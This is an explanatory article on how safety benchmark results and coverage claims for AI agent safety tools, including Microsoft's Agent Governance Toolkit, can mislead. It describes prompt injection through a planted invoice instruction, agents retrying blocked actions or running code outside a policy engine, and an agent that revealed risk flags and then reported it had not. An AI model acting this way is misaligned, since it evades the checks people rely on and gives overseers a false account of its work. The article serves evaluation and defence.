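# Reporting safety benchmark results for AI agents, and how the benefits of safety tools are overstated

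## What a safety benchmark result reports

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can send an email, run code, move money or browse the web, often taking many steps before anyone looks at the result. A safety benchmark for agents is a standard test of how often an agent does harm, including when an attacker manipulates it. Safety tools are anything people add to an agent to prevent harm. The companies and researchers who make them quote benchmark results to show that they work, with claims such as "blocks 95% of attacks" or "0% policy violations". Such a figure can be correct and still mislead a buyer about how safe the agent is.

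Safety benchmarks for AI agents are new. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, counted two from 2023 and 40 in total by early 2026. The benchmarks' developers worked largely independently and used different measures and different assumptions about the attacker, so two tools that both "passed a safety benchmark" may have passed quite different tests.

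### Where safety tools act

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of six steps. The agent receives instructions from its developer and its user. It may then look up documents and may reason about a plan. Next, it generates a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call, the result is added to the model's memory, and the loop starts again.

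Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoices. The agent opens the inbox, reads an invoice and proposes a payment, which the banking software then makes. The model reads everything in its memory as one stretch of text, including the user's request and the supplier's email, so if an attacker adds an instruction to the invoice to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, the model may follow it. This kind of attack, in which someone tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, is called prompt injection.

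Safety tools can intervene at four points. In training, long before the invoice arrives, a developer fine-tunes the model on examples where the right response to a planted order is to ignore it. An instruction is text that the developer adds to the model's input, such as a warning not to obey orders in emails, or markers that distinguish the email from the user's request. A classifier is a separate model that checks a piece of text, here the invoice, for an attack. A policy engine, such as the Agent Governance Toolkit, is software outside the model that checks each proposed tool call before it runs and allows or denies it by written rules, for instance "no email to addresses outside the company". The decision depends only on the action, not on the wording of the invoice. *APEX* (2026) similarly distinguishes defences that work on content before anything executes from defences that state in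 advance what the agent may do.

The division into four kinds is a simplification. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences against prompt injection and counted 11 that proposed detection filters (classifiers, in the terms used here), seven that changed the prompt, four that retrained the model and three that checked actions against a policy. The other approaches included tracking which data influenced which action and keeping the agent's planner away from untrusted text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses 15 classes. Some defences also combine kinds. In some of the policy systems that Wang and colleagues describe, a second language model writes new rules from each user request, so the rules can contain the same kinds of errors as other language model output.

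The measurements a tester can report depend on the kind of safety tool. Classifiers and policy engines give verdicts, which a tester can count. An instruction or a round of training gives no verdict, but may make the agent obey the attacker less often. To measure that effect, a tester has to compare the agent's behavior with and without the change.

### Cases, a scoring rule and a number

A benchmark consists of a set of cases, a rule for scoring each case, and a number that summarizes the scores. AgentDojo, a 2024 prompt injection benchmark that Li and colleagues include in their survey, has 97 tasks and 629 security cases in settings such as email, banking and travel. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated environment to determine whether the attacker achieved their goal. The summary number is the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded.

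Benchmarks differ in how they decide what counts as a failure. Of the 40 in the survey, 28 use fixed rules, seven use another language model to judge the agent's behaviour, four combine the two methods, and one uses grading guides that people wrote for each task. Rules are consistent but hard to write for new kinds of harm. A language model can grade almost anything but makes errors of its own. For this reason, NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check such judges against human judgements on a sample.

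### Four outcomes and three rates

A tool that blocks actions can block an attack or miss it, and it can allow a legitimate action or block it. Here are invented counts for a test with 200 attacks and 1,000 legitimate actions.

| | Tool blocks | Tool allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Legitimate actions | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The block rate is the share of attacks that the tool blocks, here 190 of 200, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that it blocks, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither can be calculated from the other.

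The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, for a stated attacker and number of attempts. An attack that gets past the tool can still fail, because the agent may ignore it or make a mistake carrying it out. In the table, the tool missed 10 of 200 attacks, or 5%. If six of those ten reach their goal, the attack success rate is 3%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a test of tools that guard physical agents such as robots, reports the two rates separately for this reason. Its bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the tool never intervened, and its hazard success rate, typically lower, is the share in which the harm happened.

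A false positive rate that is low per action can be high per task, because agents act many times in each task. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) gives false positive rates for four tools on one set of harmless inputs, ranging from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation classifier. If a tool wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate actions, and its mistakes are independent, a task of 20 actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). *DreamGuard* (2026) counts whole runs instead of actions. It defines the false positive rate as the share of safe runs in which the tool intervened at any point, and the "Safety Rate" as the share of unsafe runs with at least one intervention before the end. An unsafe run therefore counts towards the Safety Rate even if the tool first intervened at step nine and the damage came at step three.

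The share of attacks among the cases matters as much. In the invented test, 190 of the tool's 210 blocks stopped a real attack. If the same tool, with the same two rates, were used on an agent that took 10,000 actions, ten of them attacks, it would block nine or ten attacks and about 200 legitimate actions, so fewer than one block in twenty would be justified. Attacks are rare in most people's inboxes but common in benchmarks, which need them to measure how many a tool blocks.

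### Six things behind one percentage

Every safety benchmark result has six parts: the system tested, the cases, the attacker, the baseline, the metric and the uncertainty. In an invented example, a reader has only the headline "blocks 95% of attacks".

She doesn't know what system the testers ran. It may have been a full agent with live tools or just a classifier that read attack texts from a file. If there was an agent, its behaviour depended on both the model and the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, and it warns that two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Few published results include nearly that much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel,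 Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for AI models of all kinds. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that a second team would need to repeat the test. Their audit covers model scores rather than safety tools, but toolmakers have no obvious reason to be more thorough.

The test cases are unknown too. The 95% could refer to 20 attacks or 20,000, crude or clever, involving data theft or rude language. The toolmaker may also have tuned the tool on the same attacks it later used to calculate the score. NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep tuning data strictly separate from the data for the final score, and ranks failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in preparing a model for a test. The headline also omits whether the test included any legitimate actions. If it didn't,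 even the toolmaker doesn't know the false positive rate.

A block rate also depends on which attacks were tried, what the attacker knew, and how many tries the attacker had. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker studies the tool's responses and revises the attack accordingly, may succeed far more often than attacks a researcher wrote beforehand.

The baseline is the condition without the tool, or with a rival tool, and a reader needs its result to tell what the tool contributed. One example comes from Li and colleagues, though they were comparing models, not tools. They ran 50 cases from InjecAgent, another test of prompt injection, on twelve models. They chose the harder of its two settings because the ordinary one had produced almost no successful attacks on most models, but ten of the twelve still had an attack success rate of zero. A toolmaker could add any safety tool to one of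 those ten, repeat the test, and truthfully report that no attack succeeded, even though the rate was already zero without the tool.

As a metric, "blocks" might mean that the tool raised a flag, that it stopped an action, or that no harm followed, and these don't always occur together, as described above. The result also depends on how the testers combined the scores. If they ran each attack five times, an attack that got through once could count as a success, as a fifth of a success or, under a majority rule, as a failure.

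Finally, a result should include its uncertainty. Blocking 19 of 20 attacks and blocking 1,900 of 2,000 both give a rate of 95%. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the count, is 76% to 99% for the small test and 94% to 96% for the large one, using Wilson's standard formula for proportions. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports uncertainty properly in little space. It gives its tool's false positive rate as 0 of 110 harmless readings from realistic runs, with an interval from 0 to 2.7%, and separately as 1 of 404 on a set of artificial cases. Readers can see the count, the range and the population, and that an observed rate of 0% doesn't rule out false positives.

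### False numbers and misleading ones

A reported number is false if it doesn't match what happened in the test. The cause may be a miscount, omitted failures, or a bug in the scoring program that marked missed attacks as blocked. A second team with the same materials can usually find the error by running the test again.

A benchmark result can be reproducible and still mislead readers. If a tool blocks 190 of 200 attacks, anyone can rerun the test and confirm it, but the result doesn't show that the tool will stop 95% of the attacks on a reader's own agent, or that the agent can safely be left alone with a company's bank account. In the extreme case, a tool that blocks every action has a 100% block rate but makes the agent useless. According to Li and colleagues, 24 of their 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour. Such benchmarks can't distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses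 everything.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and argues that wording is part of the problem, because people measure resistance to specific prompts and then speak of safety in general. It prefers to call such a result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, and suggests multiplying the failure rate on the test by how often the situation comes up in real use. In its example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older chatbot model, had similar refusal rates for requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful or toxic requests (95.1%). But hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a log of real conversations, so the estimated rate of bad answers is about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate. The estimate is rough, since it relies on one log and counts every failure to refuse as a harm,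 but it shows that a reader who ranks dangers by test score alone can be off by a factor of six even if the data are correct. Whether a score measures the property in its name is a separate question, which test theory calls construct validity.

Misleading numbers are the biggest worry with safety tools. Nobody has to lie to produce one, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal it. Several parties may be at fault, or none. For example, a researcher reports all six parts of a result in a paper, a marketing page repeats only one percentage, and a buyer guesses the rest.

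People act on these percentages. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for benchmark tests. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, named business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Reuel and colleagues add regulators, who use benchmark results in their assessments. Developers must also decide from these results whether a tool is worth the slowdown and the work it wrongly blocks. Few of these readers can rerun a test, and they seldom have results from a second source. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. These readers still have little guidance. The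 NAAIMES guide does not cover how to interpret results, test safeguards or test agents.

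## Policy metrics and agent quality

A company might give its invoice agent three rules: no payment above €5,000 without a manager's approval, no email to outside addresses, and no deleting files. A policy metric measures how often the agent's actions conform to stated rules like these. One example is the violation rate, the share of runs in which the agent breaks a rule. Another is a policy engine's block rate, here meaning the share of forbidden attempts it stops. Agent quality is much broader. It covers how well and how safely the agent does its legitimate work in the conditions where it is used. For the invoice agent, that means paying the right suppliers the right amounts on time, without leaking the accounts or sending money to a fraudster.

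A tester can calculate a policy metric from the rules and a list of the agent's actions. To judge quality, the tester also has to know what the user wanted and what happened afterwards. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other:

| | The agent breaks no rule | The agent breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The work is good | It pays the right invoices within the rules | It pays the right invoices and emails each supplier a receipt, despite the rule on outside email |
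| The work is bad | It pays a forged invoice for €4,900, or does nothing at all | It pays a forged invoice for €50,000 without approval |

The company's email rule is too broad, because suppliers need their receipts, and its payment rule is too narrow to catch a forger who asks for €4,900. The violation rate would be better evidence of an agent's quality if the rules matched the real dangers more closely, but somebody has to check that match separately.

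A policy that denies every action has a 0% violation rate and a 100% block rate on any test, but the agent does no work. Making a policy stricter usually reduces violations and can also reduce how much work the agent finishes. A toolmaker who reports only violations therefore has no reason to stop adding rules.

### Attempts and blocks

An agent violates a policy when it attempts a forbidden action and nothing stops it. The rate of executed violations is therefore a product:

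executed violations = attempt rate × (1 − block rate)

The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent tries a forbidden action, and the block rate is the share of those runs in which a safety tool stops it. Training and instructions affect the attempt rate, while a policy engine affects only the block rate because it acts after the model has proposed the action.

In a hypothetical test, an agent does 1,000 runs without a policy engine. It completes 700 cleanly, attempts a forbidden action in 80 and fails harmlessly in 220. The testers then add the engine, which blocks 76 of the 80 attempts and wrongly stops 50 of the 700 clean runs.

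| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clean completion | 700 | 650 |
| Forbidden action executed | 80 | 4 |
| Forbidden action attempted and blocked | 0 | 76 |
| Clean run wrongly stopped | 0 | 50 |
| Harmless failure | 220 | 220 |

The block rate is 76 of 80, or 95%, so executed violations fall from 8% to 8% × (1 − 0.95) = 0.4%. Attempted violations stay at 8%, and clean completions fall from 70% to 65%.

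These numbers support the headlines "blocks 95% of forbidden attempts" and "cuts executed violations by 95%". They don't support "makes the agent 95% safer", because the test counted only breaches of the written rules. "The agent now follows company policy" is false, because the agent attempts forbidden actions as often as before. "A more reliable agent" is also false, because the agent finishes less work.

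The claim that "99.6% of runs complied with policy" is true, but it is probably the most misleading of these claims. Of the 996 compliant runs, 346 did not complete the task. Of those, 220 failed harmlessly, 76 were blocked with good reason, and 50 were blocked by mistake.

The example assumes that a blocked run ends there, but real agents may continue. After a denial, an agent might find a permitted way to do the task. If that happened in 50 of the 76 blocked runs, clean completions would return to 700. The agent might also retry the forbidden action in a slightly different form. If an engine stops 95% of individual attempts and its misses are independent, an agent that tries three times has about a 14% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95³). The block rate per action can therefore be considerably higher than the block rate per run.

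### Microsoft's 26.67% and 0.00%

In April 2026 Microsoft released its policy engine, the Agent Governance Toolkit, as free software with several companion packages. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* reports that the engine nearly always checks an action in under a tenth of a millisecond. The post also claims that the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a published list, but this describes which risks it covers, not how often violations occur.

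In another post that month, Microsoft reported an internal red-team test, in which testers play the attacker. They used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid. With prompt-only safety instructions, which rely on the model to obey rules stated in the prompt, the policy violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft concluded that instructions alone shouldn't count as a security boundary. The result supports this modest claim, at least for the model and instructions tested, neither of which is identified in the post.

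The post has no violation rate for the toolkit itself, but a mirrored copy of the repository's front page, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists rates of 26.67% for prompt-based safety and 0.00% for the toolkit. Imran Siddique, the Microsoft engineer who created the toolkit, has published the same comparison on the package pages of two of his own projects, *Agent OS* and *Agent Control Plane*. The *Agent OS* page also advertises a "0% policy violation guarantee". Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, had a copy of that wording by February 2026, before Microsoft's release.

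Even the 26.67% is ambiguous, because Microsoft doesn't give the number of violations. It could be 12 violations in 45 prompts, 16 in 60, or 4 in 15. Microsoft says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which suggests 12 of 45. If the count were instead 16 of 60, and every violation were on an adversarial prompt, then 16 of the 45 attacks, or 36%, would have succeeded.

The meaning of the 0.00% depends on how the testers scored a violation, which neither Microsoft's post nor the *Agent OS* page explains. The post refers readers to a benchmark file for the full method. The March 2026 edition of that file (Microsoft, 2026) describes how Microsoft timed the software on a Windows workstation, repeating most measurements 10,000 times, but these timings have no bearing on violations. To interpret the 0.00%, readers also need to know the model, the rules loaded into the engine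 and what happened to the 15 valid prompts.

There are at least two ways to score such a test. The testers could check the simulated environment after each run, as AgentDojo does, to see whether a file is gone or money has moved. The engine could fail this check, so a score of zero would be informative, though 45 attacks are few. Alternatively, they could count a violation whenever an action that the rules forbid goes through. The same rules would then both block actions and determine the score, so zero would show that the engine works as written. A working engine would score zero however often the agent attempted something forbidden, and the score would not show whether the rules are sufficient.

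A sample rule on the current package page, Microsoft's *Agent OS*, denies database queries that contain DROP or TRUNCATE, two commands that destroy data wholesale, and deletions with the condition "1=1", which is true of every row. It wouldn't stop an agent from deleting all rows with a plain command that has no condition, because that command doesn't match the pattern. A scorer using the same pattern would record no violation, although the customer table would now be empty. Under this method of scoring, a good set of rules and a bad one both get 0%. A pattern search of this kind could also stop a harmless query for orders marked DROPSHIP. The rule is only a quick-start sample, and nobody should expect it to protect a real database.

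"0% violations" under this second method is a reasonable promise about software. An engine that reliably blocks what its rules forbid is useful, and engineers can test that directly. In its launch post, Microsoft mentions more than 9,500 automated tests across the toolkit's packages, and such tests are better suited to finding bugs in the engine than 45 adversarial prompts are. The promise becomes misleading when a reader takes it as a claim about the agent.

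The package pages contain a second comparison with a similar weakness. The *Agent OS* page lists an average response of 26.1 tokens (word fragments) with prompt-based safety and 0.5 tokens with the engine, which the *Agent Control Plane* page describes as "98% fewer tokens". Any reply that contains text has at least one token, so if the average covers the agent's replies, at least half of them were empty. An empty reply is fine for a denied request and saves money, but for a valid request it usually means that the user got nothing. A policy that denied every request, including valid ones, could bring the average down to zero.

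Others have drawn more from the result than it can support. *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, a blog post by the vendor PolicyLayer, calls the comparison the cleanest benchmark in agent security that month. It says the 0% violation rate "should end the argument" about whether deterministic policy (rules that always give the same verdict on the same action) is worth the engineering cost. But whether the policy is worth it also depends on how much legitimate work the rules stop and how much harm they miss, and a violation rate measures neither. The comparison also uses a weak baseline, a bare instruction.

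### Harm that breaks no rule

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives an example of what the toolkit can't do. A policy permits an agent to read a database and to post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent reads the customer list and posts it to a public channel. The engine allows both actions because the policy permits each one.

The agent never attempts a forbidden action here, so the formula's attempt rate is zero, and so is the number of executed violations, whatever the block rate. A better engine running the same rules wouldn't help.

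The company could write another rule. Microsoft suggests searching outgoing text for patterns that look like personal data, and limiting how many tool calls an agent may make. A pattern search would probably catch a pasted list of email addresses. It would have more trouble with another of Microsoft's examples, in which an agent finds a confidential personnel document through a permitted search and summarises it in a chat message, because the summary may contain nothing that looks like a secret. The engine would need a way to judge the two actions together. In April 2026 Microsoft had such checks on its roadmap, but not in the product.

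The same page lists other gaps that a violation rate would hide:

- The toolkit doesn't detect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning. It can stop the resulting action only if a rule forbids that action.
- Its logs record what the agent attempted and whether the engine allowed it, but not whether the action worked. If a web service returns out-of-date prices, the log still shows an allowed and executed action.
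- An agent may keep a password or access token from one task while it works on the next, where an attacker could use it.
- If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, the default is to allow everything, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed".

An agent whose developers forgot to write rules can't violate any, so its recorded violation rate is 0%, the same as for an agent whose policy denies every action. A company could therefore see a perfect score whether its agent can do anything or nothing. Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, in which the engine denies every action that no rule explicitly allows. This removes the danger of an unrestricted agent but raises the risk that the agent can do nothing, because developers have to foresee every legitimate action.

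The way Microsoft reports speed on this page is a good model for reporting a violation rate, because readers learn which part of the system the number describes. The advertised figure of under 0.1 milliseconds is correct, and Microsoft explains that it measures only the rule check. When several agents communicate over a network, Microsoft says to expect 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, mostly from identity checks and network delay.

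### The case for enforcement outside the model

Policy engines can still be useful. A spending limit on a company card doesn't make the employee more honest, but it caps what the company can lose, and most companies would want the cap even for employees they trust. Microsoft makes a similar argument from older software, where mature systems put a central check in front of sensitive resources instead of relying on each application to use them safely.

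The argument is stronger for agents, because a sufficiently clever text may mislead a model about almost anything, while the policy engine checks only the proposed action. The rule "no payment above €5,000 without approval" applies however convincing a forged invoice is. It also stays in force when the developer switches to a new model, whereas an instruction that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. A manager or an auditor can read the rule and know in advance what it forbids, but nobody can tell from a model's training what the model will refuse to do.

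In the invented test, the tool prevented 76 violations but reduced clean completions by 50. As a rough guide, it is worth using if the average violation does more damage than about two-thirds of the value of a completed task (50/76 ≈ 0.66), leaving aside the tool's price. An agent that moves money would easily meet this condition, but one that formats meeting notes might not, because its violations could be trivial.

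These benefits depend on every action passing through the engine. The early *Agent OS* page claims that an agent can't bypass its kernel, the central program that enforces the rules. Microsoft is more careful on the current package page, where it explains that the engine is ordinary Python software running in the same process as the agent. For real isolation, it recommends containers, which wall a program off from the rest of the machine. If an agent can run its own code, that code may delete a file without calling the tool that the engine monitors. On its limitations page, Microsoft describes the toolkit as one of several layers, alongside filters on what the model reads and writes, checks in the application, and isolation of the machine.

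A company can have good reason to buy a policy engine even if the agent remains as error-prone as before. To find out how good the agent is, the company still needs a test that measures both the work the agent completes and the harm it causes.

### Correct and safe in the same run

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published such a test in June 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues). The test gave three agents 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's first day, handling a refund or booking a flight. The risk was that an agent would leak sensitive data while doing what the user asked, with no attacker involved.

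In one task, an assistant schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes contain a reminder to consider suing that company. The agent is correct if it invites the right five people, sends them the summary and reminds its own colleagues about the possible lawsuit, and safe if it keeps the reminder out of emails to the other company. The institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no correctness and safety criteria for each task, and a language model judged each run against them. They ran every agent ten times on every task in two separately built test systems, one in each country, for a total of 720 runs.

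Singapore's results on the six tasks it designed show how much depends on what the testers count:

| Agent | Correctness criteria met | Safety criteria met | Runs fully correct | Runs fully safe | Runs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| Model B | 91.3% | 100% | 58.3% | 100% | 58.3% |
| Model C | 80.0% | 86.9% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 23.3% |

Model A meets four in five criteria of each type, but only one run in six is free of mistakes. This isn't surprising with about ten criteria per task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would meet all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Across both test systems and both sets of tasks, the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%.

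Correctness and safety differed most clearly in a task where a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent is not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's test system, models A and C were fully correct in every run but never fully safe. A benchmark that measured only task completion would have ranked them above model B, which never leaked the information but missed a few correctness criteria.

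It's doubtful that a policy engine would have prevented that leak. Microsoft's toolkit checks tool calls, not what the agent says. In Singapore's system the agent spoke to the customer in ordinary conversation, so there was no tool call to check. In Korea's system the agent reached the customer through an ask-the-user tool, so an engine could have checked the message if it had a rule that recognised supplier details. Whether the same leak counts as an action or as text therefore depends on the harness.

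Baek and colleagues also faced a milder form of the problem of the agent that does nothing, since an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. If the agent never reached the step a safety criterion applied to, they marked the criterion as not applicable, left it out of the safety score, and reported how often this happened. It was rare in most settings, but for model C on Korea's tasks in Korea's system it reached 19.1% of safety criteria. Judges sometimes get this wrong. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise a set of software issues without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The language model judge described this as an effective precaution. A human reviewer objected that the run hadn't tested the agent's ability to remove secrets.

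An agent's own report of its compliance is even weaker evidence. In a refund task, one agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its message to the customer, and then reported that it had not revealed them.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because the evaluation covers three unnamed models and 12 simulated tasks, and a language model that played the user sometimes invented facts. The two institutes also got different results from the same tasks. On Singapore's six tasks, model B was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's system and 35.0% in Korea's. The judge seems less of a problem, because human reviewers who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. Both systems showed that an agent can do a task perfectly and still leak data, and that finding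 doesn't depend on the exact rates.

### Counting only tasks completed within policy

The "runs both" column in the table counts a task only if the agent completes it without breaking any rule. ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that use websites, calls its version of this metric completion under policy. A run scores one if the agent reaches the goal without violating any policy that applies, and zero otherwise. The final score is the average over all runs.

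An agent that does nothing scores zero on completion under policy, and so does one that finishes every task by breaking the rules. In the invented test of 1,000 runs, adding the policy engine lowers completion under policy from 70% to 65%, while the violation rate falls by a factor of twenty. A buyer who saw both numbers would understand the trade-off. Completion under policy can also rise when an engine is added, if enough agents respond to a denial by finding a permitted way to finish the task.

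Baek and colleagues used the same idea in 2026, although their safety criteria go beyond written company policies. Li and colleagues found in their survey that most benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour. Those benchmarks can't produce such a score.

A combined score loses information. A score of 16.7% doesn't show whether model A is incompetent, leaks information or both, so a developer needs the separate columns to know what to fix. The score also counts all failures equally, so an agent that forgets an attachment scores as badly as one that emails a legal threat to the wrong company. Scores are hard to compare across benchmarks because longer lists of criteria lower them.

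Like any policy metric, it also misses harmful actions that the written policy doesn't cover. If the user in Microsoft's example had asked for a chat message about the company's customers, and no rule mentioned customer lists, the agent that posted the whole list in public would have completed its task under policy.

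## What coverage means

A company can write rules only for dangers it has thought of, and the same is true of anyone who builds a safety tool or a test. Toolmakers describe how many dangers they have dealt with as "coverage", in claims such as "covers ten of ten risks". For any single risk on the list, "covered" can mean four things:

1. The tool has a feature aimed at the risk.
2. Someone has written at least one test for the risk.
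3. The tests exercise most of the ways in which the risk can occur.
4. The tool stops the risk in most of those ways.

A claim of "ten of ten" usually describes category coverage, the share of listed risks for which the tool has some relevant feature. Test coverage is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests includes, and it can be high even if the tool fails every test. Buyers mostly want to know what the tool prevents, which is harder to show than either kind of coverage.

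### Tool misuse, covered and not covered

Li and colleagues use "tool misuse" for harm an agent causes while carrying out an otherwise reasonable plan. For example, the agent might send money to the wrong account, delete files as a side effect, or make an irreversible payment without asking first.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent buys a policy engine that holds a list of permitted tools. The list is a feature aimed at tool misuse, so the vendor can mark tool misuse as covered even if nobody has tested the list. An engineer then writes a test in which the agent tries to call a file-deletion tool that isn't on the list, and the engine blocks the call. The product now has a test as well as a feature, but the agent can do the most damage with the payment tool, which has to be on the list. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that replied to the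 right invoice email but took the payment link from a different, forwarded thread. A test that checks only which tools the agent calls would miss this error.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, built from 254 scenarios in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a safety tool has to look at the details of the call and its context. The paper also describes a guard model trained on 698 other scenarios. The guard reduced attack success by 40 to 44% compared with only stating the policy in the agent's prompt, so about six of every ten attacks that succeeded against the prompt would still succeed against the guard. This is a useful improvement, and the guard also rejected fewer harmless actions, but a buyer who read that it "covers" tool misuse would probably expect more.

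The four meanings of coverage can differ widely. Suppose an agent can misuse its tools in 20 ways, the tests try six of them, and the safety tool stops five of those six. The vendor can truthfully claim that the safety tool covers the risk, that testers have tested it, and that it stopped 83% of what they tried. The evidence shows only that it stops five of the 20. It could stop all or none of the other 14, so the true share is between 25% and 95%. In practice nobody knows how many ways there are, and some will be far more common than others.

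A coverage percentage should be reported with the set of attacks it was measured on. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) presents AgentWarden, which learns what tools each type of task needs and withholds the rest. The paper claims "100% adversarial coverage on tool-call attacks". But attack success fell by only 1.4 percentage points on a set of AgentDojo attacks outside the layer that AgentWarden governs. The paper gives both results in the same sentence, so a careful reader won't be misled, but the 100% figure is much easier to quote on its own.

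### Ten of ten

Microsoft's "ten of ten" refers to a list from OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks. In December 2025, OWASP published a Top 10 for agentic applications, which includes goal hijacking (redirecting an agent to serve an attacker's goals), tool misuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. Microsoft introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit as the "first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks".

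The launch post supports this with one line per risk, naming the relevant features. For tool misuse, it lists "capability sandboxing", which limits what an agent may do, and a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For goal hijacking, it lists a "semantic intent classifier". Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10 — Compliance Mapping* has a similar table that marks each component "Covered". These tables show that each risk category has a corresponding feature, but they contain no attack success rates, so they can't show whether the features prevent attacks.

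In a later post, Microsoft also says that an automated test suite supports the mapping, and that the company mapped its 45 adversarial red-team prompts to the same OWASP list. That is four or five prompts per risk on average, and tool misuse alone can occur in more ways than that.

The toolmaker also decides what counts as full coverage. In another self-assessment, Microsoft marks its coverage of goal hijacking as "Full" and names a component called "blockedPatterns". Aegis, another open-source tool, has a detector with more than 85 prompt injection patterns, but its makers mark their coverage of the same risk as "Partial". Microsoft's component may do more than its name suggests, but a buyer who compared only the grades could easily choose a worse tool because its vendor graded it more generously. An outside check would help but may be difficult. Socket, a security company that reviewed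 the toolkit, said the semantic intent classifier was the hardest component to evaluate.

Microsoft gives more detail about a second OWASP list, which covers risks specific to MCP. It claims full coverage of seven risks and partial coverage of three: leaked passwords and access tokens, unregistered tool servers, and "intent flow subversion". To address the third, it plans deeper detection of injected instructions that alter an agent's reasoning partway through a task. That sounds much like goal hijacking, which Microsoft marks as fully covered on the agentic list. The two grades are consistent if "full" means that a feature exists, but a customer who saw only the table showing all ten agentic risks as covered wouldn't learn of the weakness.

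Coverage also depends on the edition of the list. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications — Coverage Mapping* (2026) refers to the 2025 edition of a third OWASP list but uses the categories of the 2023 edition, as Microsoft explains in a note. OWASP renumbered several risks and renamed others between the two editions. Microsoft's documents are also slightly inconsistent about OWASP's agentic list. The self-assessment that grades goal hijacking as "Full" includes 11 risks instead of ten.

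### Twelve full, seven partial and no gaps

In July 2026 Microsoft also compared the toolkit with the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide for organisations that build or use AI. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026) goes through 19 headings and marks 12 as fully addressed, seven as partially addressed and none as gaps. Unlike the launch post, it states its criteria:

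| Grade | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Fully addressed | Production-ready code, with tests and documentation, meets the requirements |
| Partially addressed | Core capabilities exist, with documented gaps or limitations |
| Gap | Neither code nor documentation addresses the heading |

A full grade requires tests, but sets no minimum for how much they must check or how many attacks the toolkit must stop. Microsoft accepted four kinds of evidence, none of which measures how much harm the toolkit prevents: code, documentation, policy templates, and benchmarks of the delay the toolkit adds.

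A "gap" is also hard to get under these criteria, because any relevant documentation avoids one. The toolkit is graded as partially addressed under "Workforce Diversity and Expertise" because the project has a code of conduct and a guide for contributors. Microsoft acknowledges that this heading is mainly a matter for organisations and typically outside the scope of such software. "Not applicable" would have been a better grade, but the scale doesn't include it.

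Some of the full grades are generous even by Microsoft's own criteria. Tracking known risks gets a full grade, although the toolkit loses its record of an agent's normal behaviour when the session ends. Microsoft documents this limitation and lists it among the gaps to fix, which fits the definition of "partially addressed". Alignment with outside requirements gets a full grade because Microsoft has written similar mappings for seven other frameworks, one of which addresses nine of 11 articles of the EU AI Act. The OWASP "10/10" appears as evidence under another heading. So a claim made on one list can raise a score on another without any new test.

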